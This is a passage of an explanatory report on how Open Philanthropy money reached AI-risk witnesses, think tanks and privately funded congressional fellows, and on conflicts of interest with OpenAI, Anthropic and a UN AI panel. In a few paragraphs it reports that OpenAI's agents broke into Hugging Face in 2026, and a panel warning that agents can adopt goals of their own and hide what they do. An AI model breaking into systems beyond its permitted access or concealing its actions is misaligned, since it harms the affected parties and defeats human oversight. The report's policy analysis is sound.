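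Politico singled out a 2020 grant to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defense policy, for the work of Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing advanced AI. Politico did not give the amount, which was $116,744 according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. That would pay for perhaps a year of one researcher's time. Larger grants funded the think tank's work on AI governance, starting with $5.1 million in July 2022, followed by a renewal of $8.3 million.

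The Center for AI Safety organized the May 2023 statement that AI poses a "risk of extinction", which some leaders of AI companies signed. Open Philanthropy had given it $5.16 million in November 2022, $1.43 million for a philosophy fellowship and other projects, and $4 million in April 2023, but then withdrew its support. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes a last payment of $1.87 million, enough for about a year of operations. The center still warns about extinction long after that year ended, so the grants seem unlikely to explain those warnings.

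Politico's story doesn't mention the Berkeley center, although its founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is one of the most prominent academic witnesses on AI risk. Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 to launch the center, according to its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, and added $200,000 in 2019 and almost $12 million in 2021. It also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*. This is by far the smallest grant discussed here, but it most clearly paid for attention to a particular person's argument.

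### What the witnesses asked for

Matheny recommended licensing, among other measures against long-term risks, to the House Science Committee in June 2023 and again in the Washington Post. In September, Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, testified alongside Murdick of CSET to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. Alstott spoke about existential risks from AI, especially the danger that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Senator Mitt Romney responded that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

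Russell testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, on a panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He wanted a federal agency for AI and a requirement that developers shut down any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.

Some of the private advice was more specific than the testimony. On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations established by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, stressed that it was not a RAND report, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that Alstott asked for this because the proposal was not yet final. That may be true, but the draft could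 already influence the staffers who had seen it, and people who had not received it could not respond.

Lawmakers may have mistaken one funder's choices for independent agreement. RAND and CSET both supplied witnesses to a House hearing in June 2023 and a Senate hearing that September. Matheny was CSET's founding director and had hired Murdick for the original team, and Alstott had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. A senator who counted RAND and CSET as two separate sources of concern in September would have been counting people with the same funder and, in effect, the same founder. But the June panel also included Rumman Chowdhury, who studies the harms of existing AI systems, and the head of Hugging Face, so members also heard from people outside this circle.

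None of this shows whether the money changed what anyone said. Open Philanthropy wrote unusually frankly on its grant pages about how it chose people, and what it wrote suggests that it favored people who already shared its concerns. In 2019 it praised Matheny as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and believed that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at low cost. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. He left for the White House in 2021, but CSET still received its $38.92 million a few months later. When Matheny moved to RAND, Open Philanthropy started giving money there too. Russell was already warning the public about superintelligent machines in 2014, two years before the first Berkeley grant.

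On the same page, Open Philanthropy worried that heavy government involvement in AI, "and especially regulation", might be premature and harmful, and that CSET could cause it by drawing attention to the subject. That worry fits badly with the idea that the funder scripted testimony. Four years later, Matheny recommended licenses to Congress. Open Philanthropy may well have changed its mind by then (its spokesman defended regulation of the most advanced models in 2023), so the passage doesn't rule out influence, but it does mean that Open Philanthropy did not set up CSET to campaign for licensing.

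Hiday told Politico that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes" and that the year's gifts did not affect its recommendations. Tessa Baker, CSET's spokeswoman, said the center had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasize AI's present harms. The Center for a New American Security said it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said many of its AI policy grantees don't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe.

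Even if every researcher at RAND writes exactly what they believe, Open Philanthropy still chose which leaders to back and which subjects to fund, and funding research on AI risk produces more of it. Independence rules are a good defense against the charge that a witness was bought, but they do little to answer the complaint that one donor has decided which honest people Congress hears from.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

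Many donors in Washington promote a cause, but this one looked worse to its critics because it was connected to companies that Congress might regulate.

Some of the connections are financial. In 2016, Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Dustin Moskovitz founded and ran. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021. Others are personal. When Politico published its story, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy and had investigated the first CSET grant, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario. Adam D'Angelo was a director of both OpenAI and Asana.

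Levine replied that the OpenAI grant supported safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the funder or its grantees. Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he funds nonprofits, to make AI safer, and promised to put any returns back into philanthropy.

These replies address personal greed fairly well, since a director with no shares doesn't get richer when the company does. But a board seat normally brings a legal duty to the company, with or without shares. And if Moskovitz's returns go to philanthropy, as he has promised, the philanthropy has more to spend when Anthropic does well. His pledge turns a personal interest into an institutional one, which is an improvement but doesn't fully remove the conflict.

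Matheny's tie was instead a seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members hold no shares and help choose the company's directors. He joined in September 2023. RAND reviewed the position for conflicts and described him as a "financially disinterested trustee". By Politico's dates, he joined after recommending licensing to the House, so the seat can't have been a reason for that testimony unless he expected it. He left the trust in December 2023, and Anthropic said this was to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work. Leaving was probably wise, because a trustee who helps choose a company's directors, whether or not he is paid, is poorly placed to advise Congress on whether that company needs a license.

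The funder's exposure to AI companies has grown since then. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, reports that Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. It also cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give between $37 billion and $100 billion a year once the companies go public. Redwood Research, one of OpenAI's outside investigators, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. In 2023 a critic could point to one couple's shares in one company, but by 2026 much of the field's expected income depended on whether two AI companies could list their shares at a high price.

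A 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give away tens of billions of dollars but have very few advisers to tell them where. If most of them ask the same advisers, the selection effect could remain about as strong as when nearly all the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, even though having more donors would normally reduce dependence on any one of them.

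A funder whose wealth rises with Anthropic's share price has a financial reason to prefer witnesses who are gentle with Anthropic. In September 2026, Kokotajlo asked the Senate for companies to use far less of their computing power to automate AI research, a change that would cost Anthropic a great deal. A Coefficient Giving grantee who asked for the same thing would be arguing against the funder's financial interest, so the company ties would be a reason to take the testimony more seriously. The ties are a better reason for suspicion when a grantee opposes a rule that Anthropic also opposes, or supports one that would hurt only Anthropic's rivals.

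### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with licensing, which "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-authored the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, summed up the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." He also thought that limits on who may do "risky" AI work would favor today's leaders.

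Levine argued the opposite. He wrote that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on companies that already have vast resources and would give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous systems would be exempt.

Suppose a license costs a developer $10 million in testing and paperwork. OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft by 2023, would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up with $50 million would lose a fifth of its money. If every developer needs a license, Raji is clearly right. If only developers of the most powerful models need one, the start-up pays nothing while it builds smaller systems, and OpenAI pays the full cost, as Levine said. The case is harder to judge when a start-up wants to challenge OpenAI's best model, because it would need a license just when it was becoming a serious competitor. Still, anyone who can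 afford to train such a model has probably raised far more than $50 million, so the fee itself would not stop them, though a regulator that was slow or too friendly with the existing companies might.

So the answer depends on where a bill sets the threshold for requiring a license and how quickly the regulator works. Politico reported that many AI experts disputed Levine's claim, but their objection seems stronger against a broad license than a narrow one.

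The AI companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, which fits the accusation. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023, the same month Matheny recommended it to the House, because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy had closer ties to Anthropic than to OpenAI, at least by 2023, so Clark's opposition is evidence against the idea that its grantees supported licensing to benefit Anthropic.

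### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Raji and Venkatasubramanian were at least as concerned about what lawmakers focused on as about licensing. Raji called the focus on speculative dangers "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing", and feared that it would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian called it "speculative science fiction" that bordered on fearmongering, and wanted to know what the claims were based on and how likely the predicted events were.

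Hiday answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Venkatasubramanian doubted that Congress could do both. He said "there's a sense that we get one shot" before Congress stops paying attention to AI.

Three years later, that prediction looks wrong. Committees held hearings on AI in 2025 and 2026, and Congress fought over whether to stop states from regulating it. But witness seats at hearings are still scarce. At the House hearing of May 2025, Amba Kak testified alongside three business and free-market witnesses, none of whom drew attention away from present harms by talking about extinction. One hearing is weak evidence, but it suggests that industry witnesses compete for the same seats, and that Raji's complaint would apply to them too.

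Venkatasubramanian's question about evidence was fair in 2023 and can be answered better now. When Russell asked the Senate for a rule about systems that break into other computers, no well-known AI agent had done so on its own initiative. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is no longer accurate to call the whole subject science fiction, but the breach doesn't show that extinction is likely, and many people who accept that the breach was serious reject that conclusion.

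Venkatasubramanian also compared the network to the one that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had built in Washington, and objected that "it's all kind of hidden". Open Philanthropy did publish the grants, often with the reasons for them and a list of its doubts, which is more than many donors to think tanks do. But a member of Congress who relied on the House disclosure forms would not have learned about any of them.

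### The House Science Committee's letter about federal research grants

The dispute reached a federal agency on 14 December 2023, when six members of the House Science Committee, including the Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to object to a plan by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to give research grants to outside groups. President Biden's executive order on AI that October had given NIST the job of setting up an AI Safety Institute, and senior RAND staff had contributed extensively to the order. Politico quoted the letter in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

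Their first complaint was about procedure. According to Lucas's spokeswoman, NIST staff told the committee on 2 November that they intended to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST didn't mention the plan at a public session on 17 November, or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December. The members also criticized the quality of AI safety research, writing that groups in the field often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". They told NIST to hold grantees to the scientific standards that apply to other federally funded research, and urged it not to sacrifice quality for speed.

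Politico identified RAND as an intended recipient, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. The members did not name RAND as a recipient, but a footnote in their letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. Lucas's spokeswoman would not confirm or deny that RAND was one of the two groups, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership.

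The same two anonymous sources said that members and staff were worried about RAND's affiliation with the funder Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk. The policy specialist also complained that the existential-risk community used no benchmarks. Someone who works for a large technology company has an interest in how the government tests AI, and readers couldn't weigh that interest without knowing the company's name. Chowdhury, who spoke on the record, took the letter as a sign that Congress was beginning to see ideological views "wrapped up in scientific language".

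The quoted passages don't make a funding accusation, although people who make such accusations often find the letter useful. The members wanted open competition, peer review and published evidence. NIST could apply those standards to RAND, to a university with no philanthropic money or to a company's laboratory, without asking who else funded them. Unlike complaints about donors, the standards also identify problems a research group can fix, such as a missing peer review. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not yet decided anything.

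Lucas and Lofgren had heard Matheny testify to their own committee six months earlier. Whatever they thought of his advice on licensing, they still objected to work by his organization, which is some evidence that lawmakers are harder to capture than the accusation implies.

### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

A similar accusation reached the United Nations in September 2026, and this time the institution made a concession. The General Assembly had established the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Bengio, who had testified beside Russell in 2023, co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa.

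The panel published its first brief on 21 September, about the Hugging Face breach. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. Two days later, Bengio asked the UN Security Council for licensing of the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

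On 25 September, the British newspaper Byline Times published Ahmed's (2026) investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of companies the panel was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Bengio, for example, is co-president of LawZero, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. LawZero is an AI safety nonprofit whose first donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

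The UN's acknowledgement that conflicts exist matters, but it is not an admission that they affected the brief. The brief is also hard to read as a favor to AI companies. The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked at the time of the breach, and it raised doubts about how the industry trains its agents. Donors with Anthropic shares might lose nothing from criticism of OpenAI's security, but the doubts about training also apply to Anthropic, which trains agents too.

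A better argument that the brief suits the industry doesn't rely on donors. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that OpenAI's system did what its developers had built it to do. The developers had given agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts followed. Describing this as a machine escaping control, they say, shifts blame from the company to the model and makes the product sound more powerful than it is. They would rather rely on legal liability, which doesn't require agreement about extinction. The panel did discuss liability and pointed out real difficulties, such as proving causation and paying for losses too large for any single firm. Tucker and colleagues think it gave far too much weight to technical fixes. Readers can judge that disagreement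 from the brief itself, regardless of who funds LawZero.

They also complain about the panel's independence, which three of them had already questioned before the Byline Times story. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues wrote in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel had left open how it secures and demonstrates its independence, and that without independence it would be hard to tell apart from the many interest groups in AI governance. The panel also includes a senior director at Google DeepMind, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). A salary from an AI developer is a more direct tie than a grant from someone who once invested in one.

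Part of the trouble goes back to the panel's creation. According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis by the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, has a plenary of all its member states that decides its conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules would let the AI panel deal with Bengio's nonprofit and the Google DeepMind salary by the same procedure, before a brief comes out instead of four days after.

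## Privately funded fellows in congressional offices

Outside organizations also pay the salaries of congressional fellows, who work in a lawmaker's office or for a committee for a fixed term, usually a year or two. Fellows give advice in private, often for months, and the public rarely learns what it was. Witnesses, by contrast, testify where opponents can hear and respond, and House witnesses must fill in a disclosure form.

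Fellows may also help committee staff choose witnesses. *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's page for applicants, lists hearing preparation among a congressional fellow's duties. In October 2023 the House Science Committee had a fellow whose salary Open Philanthropy funded, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. That June the committee had heard Jason Matheny of RAND, who once sat on the advisory board of the nonprofit that runs the fellowship. No evidence connects the fellow with the invitation, and the head of RAND is an obvious witness. But Matheny's disclosure form would not have revealed a connection if there had been one, because the form has no question about who suggested the witness.

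### How a fellowship works

Open Philanthropy's 2023 program followed the usual steps. Applicants for congressional placements needed several years of professional experience and some expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related technology. They submitted a CV, short answers about their motives and an essay of up to 500 words, and Open Philanthropy evaluated the applications with help from outside advisers. Those selected had three weeks of full-time training in Washington and another three weeks to find an office to host them. The program coached them for interviews and introduced them to hiring managers, but it couldn't place anyone in an office that didn't want them. Anyone who failed to find a host had to leave the program.

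Congressional fellows received $105,000 a year, plus $15,000 for health care. They researched technology questions, briefed members, drafted legislation and built coalitions under the host office's supervision. Remco Zwetsloot co-founded and runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that took over the program. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* that the fellow and the host decided what the fellow worked on.

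A placement lasted a year and could be extended for a second only if the fellow, the host and the funder, Open Philanthropy, all agreed. A fellow who hoped to stay therefore had some reason to keep Open Philanthropy happy, even if nobody there ever commented on the fellow's work.

Congressional offices accept fellows mostly because they can't afford experts of their own. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies Congress, said of this arrangement in Bordelon (2023), *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, "You get what you pay for." He added that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress loses their expertise just as it becomes useful. Zwetsloot wants offices to have permanent technical staff, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and hopes fellowships like his will one day be unnecessary.

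### What the law and the ethics rules allow

Politico probably named the wrong law when it said that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. Fortune repeated the claim a few days later in Lazzaro (2023), *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, repeated it in 2025.

The Act lets a "Federal agency" and certain outside organizations, including some nonprofits, lend each other employees for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines a federal agency to include the executive branch, the courts, and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It doesn't name the offices of members or committees. The government's personnel office may add "similar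 agencies" of the legislative branch, which leaves room for these offices, although a senator's personal office isn't much like the Library of Congress. The Act applies much more clearly to fellows at the Pentagon or the State Department. Fellows in Congress are subject to the chambers' own ethics rules on fellows.

In 1977 the House banned members from supplementing their office budgets with private money, after a commission recommended a "wall" between official and unofficial funds. An ethics committee soon extended the ban to free labor, since a donated worker is worth as much as a donated salary. Fellowships are an exception, but according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), the program must mainly benefit the fellow's education and must not give "undue advantage to special interests". The sponsor should be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members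 can choose their fellows, but they may not raise money for programs that place fellows in their own offices.

Under the manual, an office also shouldn't assign a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the manual's example, a pharmaceutical company offers to keep paying a scientist during a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept, as long as the scientist doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. By the same reasoning, an engineer still paid by OpenAI could advise the committee about AI in general but couldn't help write a bill that gave OpenAI an advantage.

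This test is much harder to apply to a philanthropic sponsor. Open Philanthropy wouldn't earn anything from an AI licensing law, though its main donors had invested in Anthropic and might gain or lose. The organization would get a policy that some of its staff wanted, and the manual doesn't settle whether that counts as a benefit. If it does, a heart charity couldn't pay for a fellow who works on heart disease, and most specialized fellowships would break the rule. If it doesn't, an advocacy group can pay for staff to work on the bills it cares about.

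Enforcement is weak too. Fellows whom the House doesn't pay are not its employees, and the House Ethics Committee has acknowledged since 1990 that its rules don't bind them in the same way. The committee recommends that offices get fellows to promise good conduct, but it can hold the member they work for responsible. In the mid-1990s it found that Newt Gingrich's office had broken the guidelines by using a volunteer as an "informal advisor" outside any defined educational program.

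The Senate requires more paperwork. Anyone who works there full-time for more than 90 days in a year without being a government employee must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, under Rule XLI in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. If someone works there for more than four weeks on pay from outside the federal government, their supervisor must report who pays and how much. Offices file these reports with the Senate's Office of Public Records when the fellow starts, at the end of each quarter and when the fellow leaves, according to a guide from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021). Under the guide, the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational.

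Senate fellows whose pay reaches a set threshold ($132,552 in 2021) must also file personal financial disclosures, which cover investments. Open Philanthropy's standard stipend for 2023 was below that figure even with the health care money, so a fellow who owned shares in an AI company probably didn't have to report them.

Senators' offices have to disclose who pays their fellows, although the Senate has no general rule on disclosing who pays its witnesses. The House has a disclosure form for witnesses, but the form doesn't cover fellows, and the House manual doesn't require regular reports on their pay. The Senate report covers only the immediate source of a fellow's salary. For a fellow on Horizon's payroll, that would presumably be Horizon, so a reader would still have to find out who funds Horizon.

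### How the Horizon fellowship began

Open Philanthropy began recruiting for the fellowship in 2021. It announced that the program would bring more people into US policy who could work on its "longtermism-motivated" causes, especially AI and biosecurity. (Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a major moral priority.) Open Philanthropy looked first for the right level of experience, then for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", and then for aptitude for policy work and some technical background.

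A reader asked how this fellowship differed from two older programs, TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The organizers replied that daily life as a fellow would be much the same, but that Open Philanthropy was "particularly excited" to support people who shared its focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies.

According to Good Ventures, the first grant was for $2,869,940 and came in January 2022. Open Philanthropy published the names of all 15 fellows and their hosts. Ten went to think tanks and other research or advocacy groups, three to federal agencies, and two to Congress. One worked for Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the other for a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. Most of the nearly $3 million that Politico reported therefore did not pay for congressional salaries.

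The consultants who ran the program for Open Philanthropy founded Horizon in 2022 and later took over paying the fellows. By October 2023, Horizon fellows worked for four senators who played a large part in AI legislation. Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's top three lieutenants on AI, though Young's fellow specialized in biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal had just proposed licenses for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The House Science Committee also had a fellow, and the Senate Commerce Committee had hired one full-time.

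Horizon and Open Philanthropy both told Politico that they didn't screen applicants for beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico then found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy welcomed candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to have any particular worldview. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the passage about shared interests.

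These statements don't directly contradict each other, since people can be interested in catastrophic risk and conclude that it is small. But the 2021 announcement put "alignment" with the funder's priorities ahead of expertise, which is harder to reconcile with the denial. Horizon may well have dropped this preference by 2023, but it clearly created a selection effect in the early program.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, also said that the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even when Horizon's founders were its consultants. Those consultants were choosing people for a program that carried Open Philanthropy's name, by criteria it had published, though Levine's statement may accurately describe who read the applications.

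### The objections and the replies

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at POGO, argued that the fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and shouldn't draft bills or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers might gain. Because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, he called the arrangement a conflict of interest and described it as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress."

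His principle is close to the House manual's ban on duties that benefit a sponsor. It fits these fellows less well than he suggested, since most of the offices that Politico named were in the Senate, and Open Philanthropy is not an AI company. But a conflict of interest requires only a risk of bias, and a funder with both policy goals and ties to AI companies creates that risk.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about concealment. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a supposedly separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

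Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that its fellows disagreed about existential risk, and that Horizon didn't steer them to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but didn't answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from there.

The offices mostly replied that elected officials make the decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said the fellow always worked under senior staff, and the House Science Committee said its fellow advanced the committee's priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Rounds's office didn't respond.

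### What is known about the fellows' work

It is easy to run together three different accusations: that fellows wrote policy, that they pushed a funder's view, and that someone was misled.

Fellows very likely helped write policy, because that is part of the job. Open Philanthropy told applicants to expect to draft legislation, and photographs show at least two Horizon fellows at Schumer's closed AI forum in September 2023. There is less evidence about particular bills, and no published draft or email shows that a Horizon fellow wrote a specific clause. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes support for AI research.

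Evidence that fellows pushed a funder's view is even weaker. The best example comes from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's own profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee described work "supporting export controls". Many effective altruists want such controls on advanced chips sold to China, but so do many national security hawks with no connection to the movement, and the fellow may have been doing what the committee wanted. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows are skeptical of effective altruism and of export controls. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

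A good test would compare the bills and votes of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that didn't, before and after the fellows arrived. Neither Politico nor the Examiner attempted this. It would be difficult, because offices choose their fellows, and a senator who already worries about AI is more likely to want a fellow who does too.

The first offices almost certainly knew who the funder was, since the program was called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, which is too strong for a program that advertised for applicants and listed every fellow and host on the grant page.

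Skaggs's complaint became stronger once Horizon was paying the salaries itself. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders, based on federal tax filings from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Almost half came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage donor-advised funds. These funds let people give through an intermediary, so the public can't see whose money it was or whether any came from people with large stakes in AI companies. Horizon could clear this up by naming its donors, and its refusal to answer Politico's question about Open Philanthropy's share did not help its case.

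### The science association's company-funded fellows

Zwetsloot and Levine had both defended their program by pointing to similar ones, including one run by AAAS, a science nonprofit that has sent fellows to Congress and federal agencies for 50 years. In December 2023, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six new AI fellows from AAAS. Two of them worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who also had fellows from Zwetsloot and Levine's program. The others worked for the Senate Banking Committee and Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly.

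The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. Over dinner in July, Mundie told the head of AAAS that Congress would have no AI specialists from the association until September 2024 unless it acted quickly. Mundie then asked friends at the companies for money. Kiri Wagstaff, who became Kelly's AI adviser, interviewed on 15 August, received a job offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August, according to slides by Wagstaff (2026).

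The five companies supplied about 35 percent of the money, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. Horizon contributed $150,000. AAAS said the companies could not influence who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Mundie said the initiative was entirely personal, and OpenAI agreed that he had not acted on its behalf.

Stretton made the same objection as before, saying that most people would be concerned if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. He deserves credit for applying one standard to both programs. His objection is stronger against AAAS on financial grounds, because AI legislation could cost these five companies a great deal or protect them from competitors. A fellow paid with Nvidia money who worked on chip exports would have a clearer conflict than a Horizon fellow working on the same bill. The House manual's pharmaceutical example didn't apply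 to the AAAS fellows, who all went to Senate offices, but it describes their situation well.

The objection to how fellows were selected is stronger against the early Horizon program than against the AAAS program. Open Philanthropy alone paid for Horizon's first cohort, and it told applicants what priorities it hoped they had. Bordelon found no sign that AAAS preferred applicants who agreed with the companies that helped fund its fellowships. AAAS's fellows included people who had worked at Microsoft, Meta and Google, but also a Stanford computer scientist and a researcher from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The companies were rivals that disagreed about regulation, and together they paid less than half of the costs.

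| | Open Philanthropy's first cohorts | AAAS AI fellows, 2023 | TechCongress, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Open Philanthropy | Five AI companies (about 35 percent), foundations, nonprofits and individuals | Foundations, including Knight and Ford |
| Who chose the fellows | Consultants who later founded Horizon | AAAS | TechCongress |
| Reported preference | Shared interest in long-term risks | None | Wary of people who want to work on only one technology |
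| Funders' commercial stake in AI rules | Indirect, through the main donors' investments | Direct | None reported |

TechCongress has the fewest problems of the three. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman initially funded it, but it later stopped taking corporate money. Travis Moore founded it after he had to ask a big technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill while he was working for a congressman. He argues that fellows who understand technology help Congress resist the industry. That argument applies to all three programs and is a good reason not to abolish them, but it does not explain why a company should pay for the person who is supposed to resist it.

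The most obvious corporate branding was at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, which had two technology fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation called this probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. The caucus foundation did, however, disclose the funders on its website.

### Fellows in 2025 and 2026

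By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. These numbers make it hard to describe the program as serving only one party. They are little evidence of whether it promotes a funder's views, because someone who wanted to influence AI policy would want allies in both parties.

The Examiner focused mainly on Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who had earlier tried to make House witnesses disclose their employers' foreign funding. Banks hosted a Horizon fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before foreign ones. His office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's had also written letters together about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped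 shape the bill. Banks had his own reasons to be tough on China, so the timing alone is weak evidence of the fellow's influence. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that host organizations decide what fellows work on.

The program has kept growing. Horizon was recruiting its 2027 fellows until 30 August 2026 and had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress placed another 15 people in House and Senate offices in 2026, some of whom will advise on AI and export controls, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

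Congress has done little to replace these fellows with its own staff. As of October 2026, no member of the House seemed to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to Irwin (2026), *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign ...*. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to change that by recruiting an AI fellow directly to his personal staff. If his office also pays the salary, there will be no outside sponsor to disclose.

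## Industry and foundation money behind present-harms researchers and opponents of regulation

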